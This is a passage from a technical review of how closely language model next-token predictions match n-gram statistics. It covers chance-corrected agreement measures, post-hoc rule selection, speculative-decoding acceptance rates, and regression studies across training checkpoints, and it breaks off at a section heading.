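Language models with very different designs agree closely in their predictions. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a state-space model (Mamba) and a recurrent network (RWKV) on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 training steps, the log-probabilities of any two of them had a correlation of at least 0.93. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) found, mostly in image classification, that networks with different architectures learn the same examples first.

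### Correcting for chance and difficulty

The simplest control subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For two predictors with accuracies a₁ and a₂, Geirhos and colleagues calculate error consistency as

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than between independent predictors, and 1 means complete overlap. The correction can be large. As Goel and colleagues point out, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions, and two with 50% accuracy on 25%.

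Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning for two equally accurate classifiers. It is the probability that one would have to copy the other's response, rather than answer independently, to produce the observed overlap. If their accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. For a network that is right at 60% of positions and an n-gram model that is right at 45%, the highest possible κ is 0.71. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an alternative that measures where the observed disagreement falls between the lowest and highest values possible for the two error rates.

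Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, which is a serious flaw with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Goel and colleagues avoid this by using Σ p(w)q(w), the probability that one sample from each model gives the same answer. But with this formula, two identical predictions that split their probability equally between two tokens have an agreement of only 0.5.

A bigger problem is that κ is calculated as if all positions were equally hard. Suppose two predictors are each right 90% of the time on the easy half of the positions and 10% of the time on the hard half, independently within each half. Both have an accuracy of 50%, so c_exp is 0.5. But c_obs is 0.82, which gives a κ of 0.64 even though their results are related only through the difficulty of the text.

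Comparing positions of similar difficulty fixes the problem and brings κ down to 0 in this example. For speculative decoding, *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) groups positions by the entropy of the larger model's prediction, −Σ p ln p, which is high when many tokens are plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates chance agreement on wrong answers separately for each question, using the wrong answers of other models.

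*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), which compares the sentences that models and readers pick out of a document, shows how much such a correction matters. Two models shared 62.3% of their choices, but 42.0 points of that came from the sentences' positions in the document. An earlier version of the correction contained an estimation error that made even simple algorithms seem to agree with each other more than people did.

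### Agreement on wrong tokens

Another control looks only at tokens that the network gets wrong:

E = (positions where both choose the same wrong token) / (positions where the network is wrong)

The actual next token can't explain agreement at these positions, but a "wrong" token can still be the best prediction. In the ferry corpus, "noon" follows "at" three times out of four, so it is the best choice even when the next token happens to be "six". Both predictors can therefore agree on a wrong token because they approximate the same distribution of possible next tokens.

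Large models also share errors with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option, and that more accurate models agree more often. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of such questions. An n-gram model's agreement with a network's errors is therefore evidence for counts only if it is higher than that of a similarly accurate predictor without an n-gram table.

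The most informative positions are where the rest of the text contradicts the counts. Suppose "noon" is the most frequent word after "the ferry leaves at" in the training data, but the phrase appears in a notice that has already said the noon ferry no longer runs. If the network still favours "noon", it is relying on the last few words. If it switches to "six", the counts have at most a limited influence.

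### Counts from another corpus

If a network's predictions match its training counts because it has stored those counts, they should match counts from text outside its training data less well. Michaelov and colleagues studied some models trained on the Pile and others trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. When they repeated their regressions for each group using counts from the other group's corpus, the fit barely changed.

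This weakens the case that the resemblance depends on the particular training text. The network could still be using stored counts, because the two corpora largely share the statistics of ordinary English, and it could have learned those from either one. A sharper test would use only phrases with clearly different counts in the two corpora. If "leaves at" usually precedes "noon" in one and "six" in the other, one can check which word the network predicts.

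### Changing a count

The strongest control is to change a count and see whether the prediction follows. This is easy with an editable table like that of Magnusson and colleagues. For an ordinary network, one has to change the training text and train again. The result could be expressed as a ratio:

response = change in ln p(w | h) / change in ln q(w | h)

If editing the training text doubles the count probability of "six" after "leaves at", and retraining raises the network's probability from 0.30 to 0.45, the response is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 0.6. A count table with no smoothing would have a response of 1.

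In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this type with facts. They took early saved versions of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and repeated the next stretch of training, after replacing documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", with unrelated ones. Accuracy fell on the facts that the original models had learned in that stretch but hardly changed on others. Accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either part, which was 17–44% of the data.

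Nadkarni and colleagues also swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, which reduced the models' gender bias. This is closer to editing a count, because the documents otherwise stayed the same. But both experiments concern words anywhere in the same document, so they are only indirect evidence about n-grams. They also take a lot of computation, because identical training runs gave different results and each run had to be repeated three to five times.

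*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) estimates causal effects from existing models and data, without retraining. It reports that co-occurrence affects the predictions of models similar to BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. The estimates depend on an assumed diagram of which factors influence which.

Even if retraining clearly changes a network's predictions, that doesn't prove the network stores counts, because any good learner's predictions will follow its training text. Checking which other predictions change would help. If the retrained network also favours "six" after "departs at", it has generalised from the edited text, which a count table can't do.

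### Choosing a rule after seeing the prediction

Nguyen compared a transformer with many n-gram rules. Some use only the last few tokens, while others drop tokens from the middle of the history or allow any token in their place. For each prediction p, the method picks the closest rule in a set R:

r* = the rule r in R with the smallest TV(p, r)

Choosing the rule after seeing the prediction it is supposed to account for raises agreement. Suppose each rule has a 30% chance of matching the network's top token, independently of the others. The chance that at least one matches is 83% with five rules and 97% with ten. Nguyen's rules overlap heavily, so the effect is smaller, but choosing the rule afterwards gave 78.0% agreement, compared with 56.7% for a fixed backoff rule.

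Nguyen describes the extreme case, in which the set has one rule for each token in the vocabulary, giving that token a probability of 1. One of these rules always matches, so agreement is 100%. To show that the actual rules do better than this, Nguyen also reports the total variation distance, which falls as the set grows. Rules that always name a single token would do badly on this measure, because their distance is at least 0.5 whenever the network divides its probability equally between two tokens. However, adding even irrelevant rules can never increase the smallest distance, so a falling distance is only partial evidence that the actual rules do better.

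The choice of rule can itself carry a lot of information. Nguyen's largest set has 378 distinct rules, so picking one can convey up to 8.6 bits, compared with about 15 bits for naming any token in the model's vocabulary.

To correct for this, one can fix a single rule in advance, as with backoff. Less restrictively, one can train a selector that chooses a rule from the history alone, then test it on new text. One can also repeat the after-the-fact selection with rules from randomly exchanged histories and see how much agreement remains. This last check follows the advice of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives because methods for interpreting networks can similarly produce plausible explanations of random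 networks.

Nguyen presents the selected rules as descriptions of the predictions, not explanations, because the method gives no way to know in advance which rule will fit.

### What each measure can establish

| Measure or control | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | How often both predictors make the same first choice | Similar probabilities or a shared mechanism |
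| Total variation distance | How much probability the two assign differently | The reason for the overlap |
| Variance explained | How well counts predict the network's log-probabilities on a given sample | Equal probabilities, or the same result on other text |
| Loss share | How much of the network's average improvement counts alone achieve | Improvement on the same tokens |
| Responsibility | How much of a token's probability in a mixture comes from counts | Whether the network would have chosen the token anyway |
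| Flip rate | How often counts change the first choice | Whether the change is an improvement |
| Change in loss, table switched off | How much a finished model relies on its table | How well a model trained without one would do |
| Change in loss, trained without a table | What the table adds to this type of model | How the original model uses its table |
| Shapley value | A division that adds up and doesn't depend on order | A uniquely correct share |
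| Chance-corrected agreement | Overlap beyond that of independent predictors with the same accuracies | A shared mechanism, unless difficulty is also held constant |
| Agreement on wrong tokens | Overlap that the actual next token can't explain | That the network uses counts |
| Counts from another corpus | Whether the match depends on the particular training text | That the network hasn't stored common statistics |
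| Changing a count | Whether predictions respond to the count or the text behind it | That the network stores a separate record |
| After-the-fact rule selection | That some rule in the set resembles the prediction | That anyone could have picked the rule in advance |

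## How often does an n-gram rule pick the same next token as the model?

Nguyen provides the most direct measurement by comparing small transformers with n-gram counts from their training text. On simple children's stories, the n-gram rule's top token matched the model's 78% of the time when the rule was chosen after seeing the model's predictions. A fixed backoff rule matched the model's top token at 57% of positions in the stories and 44% in Wikipedia articles.

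### Keeping, dropping and replacing tokens

Each rule does one of three things with each of the last seven tokens. It keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then finds every place in the training text where the resulting pattern occurs and counts what comes next:

P(w) = C(pattern, w) / C(pattern)

Nguyen modelled these options loosely on attention, which can use a token, ignore it, or treat it the same as similar tokens. After "the tired dog", for example, the next word may not depend on whether the dog is tired, brown or furry.

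The ferry corpus shows how the options differ. Suppose the text ends in "ferry stops at", which never occurs in the corpus. Network A gives "six" a probability of 0.5 and "noon" 0.4. Network B gives "noon" 0.75 and "six" 0.2. Both spread the rest over the other eight tokens. The last two columns give each rule's total variation distance from each network.

| Rule | Pattern | Matches | noon, six | From A | From B |
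|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep everything | ferry stops at | 0 | undefined | | |
| drop "stops" | ferry at | 0 | undefined | | |
| wildcard for "stops" | ferry (any token) at | 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| drop "ferry" | stops at | 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| drop "ferry" and "stops" | at | 4 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Of the five rules, the wildcard rule is closest to network A's prediction, and "at" alone is closest to network B's. Both networks see the same history, so which rule is closest depends only on the network's prediction. Backoff would use "stops at" for both, because that is the longest ending of the history that occurs in the corpus.

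Many combinations amount to the same rule. For instance, replacing the oldest token with a wildcard has the same effect as dropping it. Nguyen counts 2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233 distinct rules for maximum history lengths of one to six tokens, and 378 for seven. The last number is probably an error, since the pattern continues with 610. There are 377 rules that reach back exactly seven tokens, and adding the rule for overall token frequencies gives 378.

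### Results on children's stories

The main experiment used TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on the collection's 480 million tokens for four epochs and counted n-grams in the same text. The test set was 100 held-out stories, about 22,000 tokens in total.

The table shows the percentage of positions at which the transformer and the closest rule had the same top token. The numbers of rules include the one for overall token frequencies.

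| Rules to choose from | Number of rules | Up to 1 token | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 7 | Distance at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard | 378 or 610 | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 0.274 |
| Keep or drop | 128 | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 | 0.335 |
| Suffixes (the last few tokens, without gaps) | 8 | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 0.381 |
| Backoff, fixed in advance | 1 | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 0.466 |

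The backoff rule gains only 2.1 points from the sixth and seventh tokens of history, because most histories that long are rare or absent in the training text. The full set gains 9.2 points from the same two tokens. Its patterns with gaps match more often, and each extra token multiplies the number of rules to choose from.

Nguyen calls 78% perhaps remarkably high, because the transformer itself predicts the actual next token correctly at only 69.6% of positions. The closest rule must therefore pick the same wrong token as the transformer in at least 8.4% of all positions, or more than a quarter of the transformer's errors. How the rule is selected can explain this overlap, because a rule chosen for its closeness to the transformer's prediction will tend to share its mistakes.

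The fixed rule's 56.7% agreement with the transformer is lower than the transformer's accuracy, so all of that agreement could in principle be on easy tokens that both predict correctly.

### What separates 78% from 57%

Backoff and the suffix rules use the same counts and differ only in how much history they use. Backoff always takes the longest available history, while the suffix result uses whichever of eight lengths comes closest to the transformer's prediction. Choosing the length after seeing that prediction raises agreement from 56.7% to 65.6%. Adding rules with gaps and wildcards raises it by another 12.4 points. Some of these rules probably describe the transformer's behaviour better, but having many more rules to choose from also makes a match more likely, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

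The suffix rule closest to the transformer's prediction can be a poor guide to where that prediction came from, as one of Nguyen's examples shows. In a story about a rhinoceros called Roxy, one sentence ends with "and hills", and the next begins with "One day". The closest rule here uses a six-token history that occurs only once in the training text. Its single continuation gets a probability of 1, so the rule fits well whenever the transformer is almost certain of the same token. But the training text has more than 700,000 sentences that begin with "One day" and a comma, and the transformer surely learned to predict the comma from those.

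In other cases, the chosen rule seems more natural. After "Roxy loved to", the transformer and the closest rule both predict "play", although the story continues with "climb". That rule matches a full stop, any token, and then "loved to", so it also applies to sentences about characters with other names.

Nguyen separates the form of a prediction from its selection. A prediction has a simple form if some n-gram rule gives approximately the transformer's probabilities. Selection is which rule does so at a given position, and it may be complicated. The 78% method describes predictions without explaining them, because it doesn't explain how the rule is selected. The backoff rule could write a new story on its own, but the 78% method can't write anything without the transformer's predictions, which it uses to choose a rule.

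### Wikipedia and model size

For Wikipedia, Nguyen trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for one pass over 4.4 billion tokens and tested it on ten stretches of 2,048 tokens. The closest rule, chosen afterwards, picked the model's top token at 65.0% of positions, while the backoff rule, fixed in advance, picked it at 43.9%. This gap of about 21 points is almost the same as on TinyStories. The model itself predicted the actual next token 54.9% of the time.

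The higher figures in the paper's abstract, 79% for TinyStories and 68% for Wikipedia, come from using a different distance to choose the closest rule. This distance is the largest difference in probability between the rule and the model for any one token, so it tends to favour rules that get the model's most likely token right.

On Wikipedia, backoff picked the same next token as the model 43.9% of the time with either four or seven tokens of history. Its distance from the model grew slightly with the longer history, from 0.597 to 0.600. Backoff uses the longest match, which often occurs only once or twice, instead of a shorter history that has more reliable counts.

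Nguyen also compared three model sizes, each trained for one pass through the data. Agreement in this table is with the closest of all the rules:

| Parameters | TinyStories: accuracy | TinyStories: agreement | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 63.2 | 77.9 | 50.0 | 63.8 |
| 420M | 65.9 | 77.9 | 52.3 | 64.3 |
| 1.4B | 66.9 | 78.2 | 54.9 | 65.0 |

Larger models predict the text better, but their agreement with the closest rule hardly changes. With rules limited to one token of history, agreement falls slightly, from 25.9% to 24.3% on Wikipedia. The results by model size don't include a fixed rule, so they don't show whether larger models move away from backoff. The falling correlation between Pythia models and a fixed 5-gram model suggests they might. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*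 also reports a lower correlation for models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, so repeated text may make a model more like a count table.

### Predictions that stay the same when training is repeated

To find out which predictions the rules match, Nguyen trained the 160M model five times, changing only the order of the training text. The test used about 6,000 seven-token histories from TinyStories, ranging from unique to very common. One suffix rule had to fit all five models at once, which is stricter than fitting a single prediction.

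For common histories, the models' predictions tended to be close to the corresponding 8-gram counts, but frequency did not reliably predict how close they would be. Among histories that occurred only once, some predictions were close to the counts and others had almost nothing in common with them. Agreement between the five models was a better predictor. When their predictions were similar, some suffix rule was usually close to all of them, even if the full history was rare. In those cases, a shorter part of the history often had suitable counts. About 6,800 six-token histories from Wikipedia showed the same pattern.

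No fixed rule can closely fit predictions that vary a lot between training runs, because if a rule is on average 0.1 away from the five predictions, the predictions can be at most 0.2 away from each other on average. That follows from arithmetic, but it is an empirical finding that stable predictions usually do have a rule that fits them. Nguyen suggests treating the unstable predictions as noise.

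The relationship between distance and variability is weaker evidence for counts than it may seem, because models also agree on obvious continuations. After "Once upon a", all five models will give "time" nearly all the probability, and so will any sensible count table. Plots of distance against variability can't separate these cases from ones in which several tokens are plausible and the models still reproduce the proportions in the counts. Comparing only positions with similar entropy would separate them.

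Nguyen also tested how well transformers learn bigram counts, training one in the usual way and another that could use only the current token. When both were given single tokens, the restricted transformer's predictions came much closer to the bigram counts. The ordinary transformer almost always saw tokens with other text before them, so it was rarely trained to predict from one token alone. Both models fit the counts worst for rare tokens.

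### From short histories to long ones

Early in training, the transformer's predictions move closer to those of n-gram rules of every length. Later, they move away from rules with up to four tokens of history but keep moving closer to rules with six and seven. The closest rule's top token also matches the actual next token more and more often. Nguyen compares this to a curriculum in which the model learns simple statistics first and then replaces them with more complex ones.

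The comparison takes all its counts from the complete training text, including text the model had not yet trained on. Nguyen considers this unimportant for common n-grams. A more basic limitation is that any model would look more like a long-history table as it learned to use more of the context, whether or not it stored counts.

Training for too long reverses some of this progress. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, by which point its loss was still falling on the training text but rising on new stories. When the model could see only the last two to seven tokens, its loss eventually rose on both. It was evidently memorising whole passages and losing some of what it had learned about short histories. A rising loss on short pieces of the training text can therefore show when to stop training, without any held-out text.

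### Drafting text for larger models

Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks several tokens from a faster drafter in a single pass, provides similar evidence for larger models. According to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), under greedy decoding the large model accepts a drafted token only if it is the model's own top token and the model has accepted every drafted token before it. If the drafter proposes only one candidate sequence at a time, the acceptance rate of the first token therefore equals top-token agreement, measured on text that the model writes.

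*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives acceptance rates for simple count tables and for small neural networks. These are the percentages under greedy decoding:

| Large model | Text | Single-token frequencies | Bigrams | Smaller networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-like, 97M | free text | 3 | 5 | 88 |
| T5-XXL, 11B | English to German translation | 8 | 20 | 75–82 |
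| T5-XXL, 11B | summaries | 13 | 23 | 65–74 |

The 88% is for a network with only 6 million parameters, so even a tiny network can agree with a larger one far more often than a bigram table does. The 5% for bigrams is much lower than the 30% that Nguyen found with one token of history. Nguyen's use of simple stories can't fully explain the gap, because the same rule reached 24% on Wikipedia. The 5% comes from text that a small model wrote greedily without a prompt, an unusual sample that may account for some of the difference.

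Longer histories make better drafts. In *REST*, He, Zhong and colleagues (2023) search a corpus for the longest match with the end of the current text, up to 16 tokens, and use the most frequent continuations as drafts. They tested this on Python programming problems with CodeLlama 7B, a code-writing model. The model produced 1.96 tokens per pass with 0.9 gigabytes of stored code and 2.65 with 27 gigabytes. One token in each pass comes from the model itself, so it accepted an average of 0.96 and 1.65 drafted tokens per pass. Allowing matches longer than six tokens made almost no difference to speed.

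Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, repeated the test on three sizes of Vicuna, a chat model from 2023, with greedy decoding. The table gives tokens per pass, including the model's own:

| Model | Mixed tasks | Python problems | Mathematics in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.82 | 2.06 | 1.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.82 | 2.07 | 1.31 |
| Vicuna 33B | 1.81 | 1.98 | 1.32 |

A rough conversion makes these figures easier to compare with agreement rates. If every drafted position has the same chance a of acceptance, and drafts can be long, the average number of tokens per pass is

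1 + a + a² + … = 1 / (1 − a)

A value of 1.82 then corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 45%, 2.06 to 51%, and 1.29 to 22%. But REST submits up to 64 drafted tokens at once, in branches of alternative continuations, and a position counts as a success if any alternative matches the model's choice. This resembles choosing an n-gram rule after seeing the model's choice, so the single most frequent continuation would match less often.

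The result depends a lot on the kind of text and only a little on the size of the model. On the Chinese mathematics problems, copying earlier passages from the prompt and the answer worked much better than searching a corpus, and yielded 2.57 tokens per pass with Vicuna 7B. The copied drafts use in-context counts, which come from the current text, not the training corpus.

Tsur, Adar and Levy (2026), in *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models*, report acceptance separately for each position in the draft, which is closer to what Nguyen measured. They drafted answers to medical questions for small models fine-tuned for the task, combining n-grams from a collection of expected answers, with a weight of 0.75, and n-grams from the prompt. The models accepted the first drafted token 57% of the time on questions about a medical text in the prompt, where copying helps, and 39% of the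 time on another set of questions. They accepted later tokens less often. On the first set, generation was 3.15 times as fast as without drafts when both sources were used, and 1.63 times as fast with only the n-grams from expected answers.

These rates are for narrow tasks with repetitive answers, and they would probably be lower for open-ended writing. Tsur and colleagues found that just four different word pairs make up 80% of all the pairs in the expected outputs for judging the sentiment of financial news, compared with about 169,000 for creative writing. No single agreement rate therefore applies to all kinds of text.

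Bigrams taken from the model instead of a corpus are also poor drafts on their own. *The N-Grammys* (2024) obtains them by giving a model each vocabulary token with no other context. The model's top choice then seldom matches its prediction in a full text, although the right token is often among the next few candidates. When Tsur and colleagues used only these bigrams, generation was just 1–4% faster than without drafts.

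### Exact matches miss similar passages

An exact search misses passages with the same meaning but different wording. In *DReSD*, Gritta, Xue and Lampouras (2025) compared exact search with a search for similar contexts over the same stored text. They represented each context by the model's final vector before the unembedding, and took drafts from the passages with the most similar vectors. Acceptance rates with this method were on average 87% higher than with exact matching, on models from the Llama 2 family with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

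The corpus therefore contains many usable continuations that an exact n-gram lookup misses. This doesn't mean that counts explain more of the prediction, because the vector comes from the model and already contains most of the information about its next token. The method also discards drafts that don't begin with the token the model has just chosen. As in Pather's experiment with Shakespeare's plays, the network performs the difficult step of recognising similar passages.

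Gritta and colleagues got better results when they filled the store with the Llama models' own answers instead of ChatGPT's. Low acceptance may therefore partly reflect a difference in style between the corpus and the model, not only the limits of short histories.

### No measurement yet for a current large model

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Nguyen's comparison on a current large model. The largest transformer in that comparison has 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest model in the tests of corpus drafts is Vicuna 33B. Newer systems for speculative decoding mostly use n-grams to assist a neural drafter. *DART* (2026), for example, uses a 43.5-gigabyte table of trigram counts from Dolma 3 to score candidate tokens that a network proposes. Acceptance rates for such systems don't show how well the counts would do alone.

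Later papers nevertheless cite the result for language models in general. Michaelov and colleagues carefully describe it as showing that one can construct a matching rule for 68–79% of predictions. Tsur and colleagues go further, citing it as evidence that large language models often behave like high-order n-gram models. The figures for the fixed rule support such a claim only for small models and simple text, and even there the rule misses the model's top token about half the time.

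Nguyen doesn't expect literal n-gram rules to account for what the best models do, such as writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Tasks in invented languages are an even clearer case. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes an invented language in which the verb comes last and takes endings such as "-qw" for the past tense. For most of the rules the paper tests, n-gram counts from large corpora don't rank any part of the correct answer first.

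The OLMo models have public weights and training data, so researchers could test this directly on a larger model. They could count the n-grams in the training data, fix a backoff rule in advance, and measure how often the rule agrees with the model on stories, encyclopedia articles, code and answers to questions separately. Measuring how often a small neural network trained on the same data agrees with the model would show how much agreement to expect from any competent predictor.

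## How much of the variation in word probabilities do n-grams explain during training?

Nguyen's comparison covers a few small transformers and mainly their top predictions. Michaelov and colleagues compared n-gram statistics with the word probabilities of many more models, at many points in training. Word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning together explained up to 98% of the variance in these probabilities, at a stage when the models had learned little except how common each word is. In fully trained models, the same three predictors explain much less, but still at least half.

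### What the regression compares

The study covers 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most come from the Pythia transformers, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The rest come from two sizes of GPT-2 and from small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves. They trained these small models on only about 2 billion tokens, so the results for Mamba and RWKV cover only early training.

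Each test item is one word from a sentence on a web page, with at least four words before it. Michaelov and colleagues excluded sentences that occur in the models' training data. They fitted a regression to 77,999 words and checked it on another 39,474:

log p(w) ≈ b₁ · log frequency + b₂ · log 5-gram score + b₃ · similarity + constant

Here p(w) is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. The 5-gram score uses stupid backoff. The similarity score is the cosine between the word's vector and the average vector of the words before it, using vectors from fastText, an older embedding model. "Harbour" would score high after a sentence about ferries, even if those exact words never preceded it in the corpus.

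The regression used variables rescaled to the same spread, so its coefficients show how strongly predictions follow each predictor when the other two stay fixed. It fitted the second set of words almost as well as the first, so overfitting doesn't explain the high figures.

### The 98% comes from the start of training

All the models went through the same three phases:

| Phase | Coefficient of frequency | Coefficient of 5-gram score | Variance explained |
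|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises sharply to its peak | zero or slightly negative | rises to a peak of 86–98% |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply | falls sharply |
| 3 | levels off above zero | levels off | 50% or more |

Peak explained variance ranges from 86% to 98% across models. The 5-gram coefficient is about zero in this phase, so nearly all of the explained variance must come from word frequency, with perhaps a little from similarity.

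Language models' output matches word frequencies most closely very early in training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how far the output of two Pythia models was from word frequencies in Wikipedia text. The 410-million-parameter model came closest at step 256 and the 1-billion-parameter model at step 128, both within the first 0.2% of the 143,000 training steps.

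A high figure at this point is weak evidence about the finished model. If a network has learned only token frequencies from the ferry corpus, it gives "noon" a probability of 3/24 whatever comes before it. Frequency then explains 100% of the variance in the network's predictions, because nothing else affects them. Its top prediction is always "at" or the full stop, the two most frequent tokens, so it is correct about one time in six.

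Michaelov and colleagues report that n-grams explain at least 50% of the variation in word probabilities in the largest models at the end of training, but they show the exact values only in graphs. The share explained levels off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters and falls furthest in the largest ones.

### How much is due to n-grams alone?

The 50% also includes variance explained by similarity in meaning, which keeps a positive coefficient throughout most of training. Michaelov and colleagues don't report how much variance the two n-gram predictors explain without similarity. Leaving it out might reduce the figure only slightly, because similarity correlates with frequency (at about 0.35 or 0.68, depending on the word vectors).

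Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, give separate figures for a smaller model. They trained five copies of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and followed their predictions for a million tokens of new text. They then used properties of each token and its context to predict its average loss over the last quarter of training:

| Predictors | Variance explained |
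|---|---|
| Token frequency | 26.8% |
| Token frequency and 5-gram probability | 59.3% |
| Both, plus context length, context frequency, diversity of contexts and part of speech | 61.2% |

N-gram statistics therefore account for nearly everything that this regression explains. The split between frequency and 5-grams depends on which comes first, just as the previous measures depended on the order of removal. Given their correlation of 0.63, 5-gram probability alone would also explain about 59%, so frequency adds almost nothing to it.

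The 59% may be somewhat too high for any single checkpoint, because Chang and colleagues averaged the losses over many checkpoints and all five copies, which removes fluctuations that n-grams can't predict. The figure is probably lower for larger models. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* reports a correlation of 0.44 for Pythia 2.8B. If this is a Pearson correlation, 5-grams alone explain 0.44², or 19%, of the variance on the text that paper used.

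### A share of variance is not a share of decisions

The regression uses only the probability of the word that came next, but a model's first choice also depends on the probabilities of all the other words. The result therefore does not mean that half of a large model's predictions come from n-grams. Suppose a count table gives "noon" 0.6 and "six" 0.3, and a network gives "six" 0.3 and every other word less than 0.1. If the next word is "six", the two log-probabilities match exactly, but the table's first choice is "noon" and the network's is "six".

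Most of the variance in log-probability also comes from large differences, such as those between common and rare words. A predictor can capture these and still be too imprecise to choose between two likely words. If log-probabilities in a test have a standard deviation of 3 nats, an R² of 0.5 leaves a typical error of 3 × √0.5, or 2.1 nats, which puts the estimated probability off by a factor of about eight. Even an R² of 0.98 leaves an error of 0.42 nats, or a factor of 1.5, which is enough to reverse the order of "noon" at 0.45 and "six" at 0.40.

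### Word frequencies first, then longer n-grams

The first stages of training are easy to see in the text that models generate. Chang and colleagues had their models complete 100 passages at several checkpoints, with settings that strongly favour the most probable tokens. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models generally wrote coherent sentences, still with some repetition.

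The models' losses on individual tokens followed the same order. Their correlation with token frequencies peaked around step 1,000, followed by their correlations with 2-grams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams in turn. Michaelov and colleagues found this sequence in every type of model they tested, and Nguyen's models also moved from shorter rules to longer ones.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical argument for why networks learn from short n-grams before longer ones. They write a text as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each combination of position and token. The average product of two entries is the probability that two particular tokens occur at two particular positions, which is a 2-gram statistic. Products of more entries give statistics for longer n-grams. They then expand the network's expected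 loss as a series whose successive terms involve longer n-grams, and argue that the early terms matter most at the start of training. This argument motivates the claim but doesn't prove it, because it assumes that the network's derivatives are well behaved.

Another, simpler reason is probably that every position in the training text provides evidence about token frequencies, while a particular 5-gram may not come up for thousands of steps.

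N-gram statistics can also help predict when a small model will learn a fact. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests this on models with 70 and 160 million parameters, using a formula based on corpus n-grams to predict how far ahead the correct answer is at each checkpoint. During training, the formula's weights shift from single tokens to longer n-grams, and the trigram weight ends up 2.7 to 4.9 times the single-token weight. On new facts, the formula explained 77.5–79.2% of the variance. That variance includes changes during training, so the percentage isn't comparable with the figures for finished models. For these facts, the formula's predictions of when a model would learn them were typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

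### Tests on text generated from n-grams

A correlation can fall because a model has learned something besides n-grams. Belrose and colleagues tested more directly whether models still make n-gram predictions. They generated text from the token frequencies and bigram counts of the Pile, and measured the loss of Pythia models on this text throughout training. The generated text has no grammar or topic beyond what the counts produce, so a model that predicts from the same counts achieves the lowest possible average loss. Predictions based on other patterns in real text tend to raise the loss.

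In text generated from the ferry corpus's bigrams, "noon" follows "at" 75% of the time, regardless of the earlier words. A bigram model has an average loss of 0.56 nats after "at". A better model of the real corpus has learned that "noon" and "six" are equally likely after "ferry leaves at", so its average loss after those words in the generated text is 0.69 nats.

The Pythia models behaved this way at first. Their loss on text generated from single-token frequencies and from bigrams reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. The low point came earlier for single-token text. On text generated from 3-grams, the loss levelled off at a similar stage but did not rise.

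After that, the loss on both kinds of text fell again. The losses at different positions suggest that the models were now using in-context counts, taken from the passage itself, rather than returning to their stored counts. Early in training, Pythia 12B had the same loss at the beginning and end of a generated passage, but at later checkpoints its loss fell as the passage went on. For bigram text, this drop within a passage appeared only after step 8,000.

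Smaller models got worse again late in training. Belrose and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated features displace the early n-gram features, and that larger models have enough capacity to keep both.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that even fairly small models keep n-gram information. They trained linear regressions to estimate a token's frequency and its bigram and trigram probabilities from a model's running vectors. To correct for answers the regressions had memorised, they subtracted the score that the same kind of regression achieved on randomly assigned values. The remaining score stayed high even after the model's output moved away from the n-gram distributions. Bigram subnetworks also persist to the end of training. Training therefore probably doesn't erase the early statistics, whether or not the finished model uses them.

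### Larger models end further away, especially on rare words

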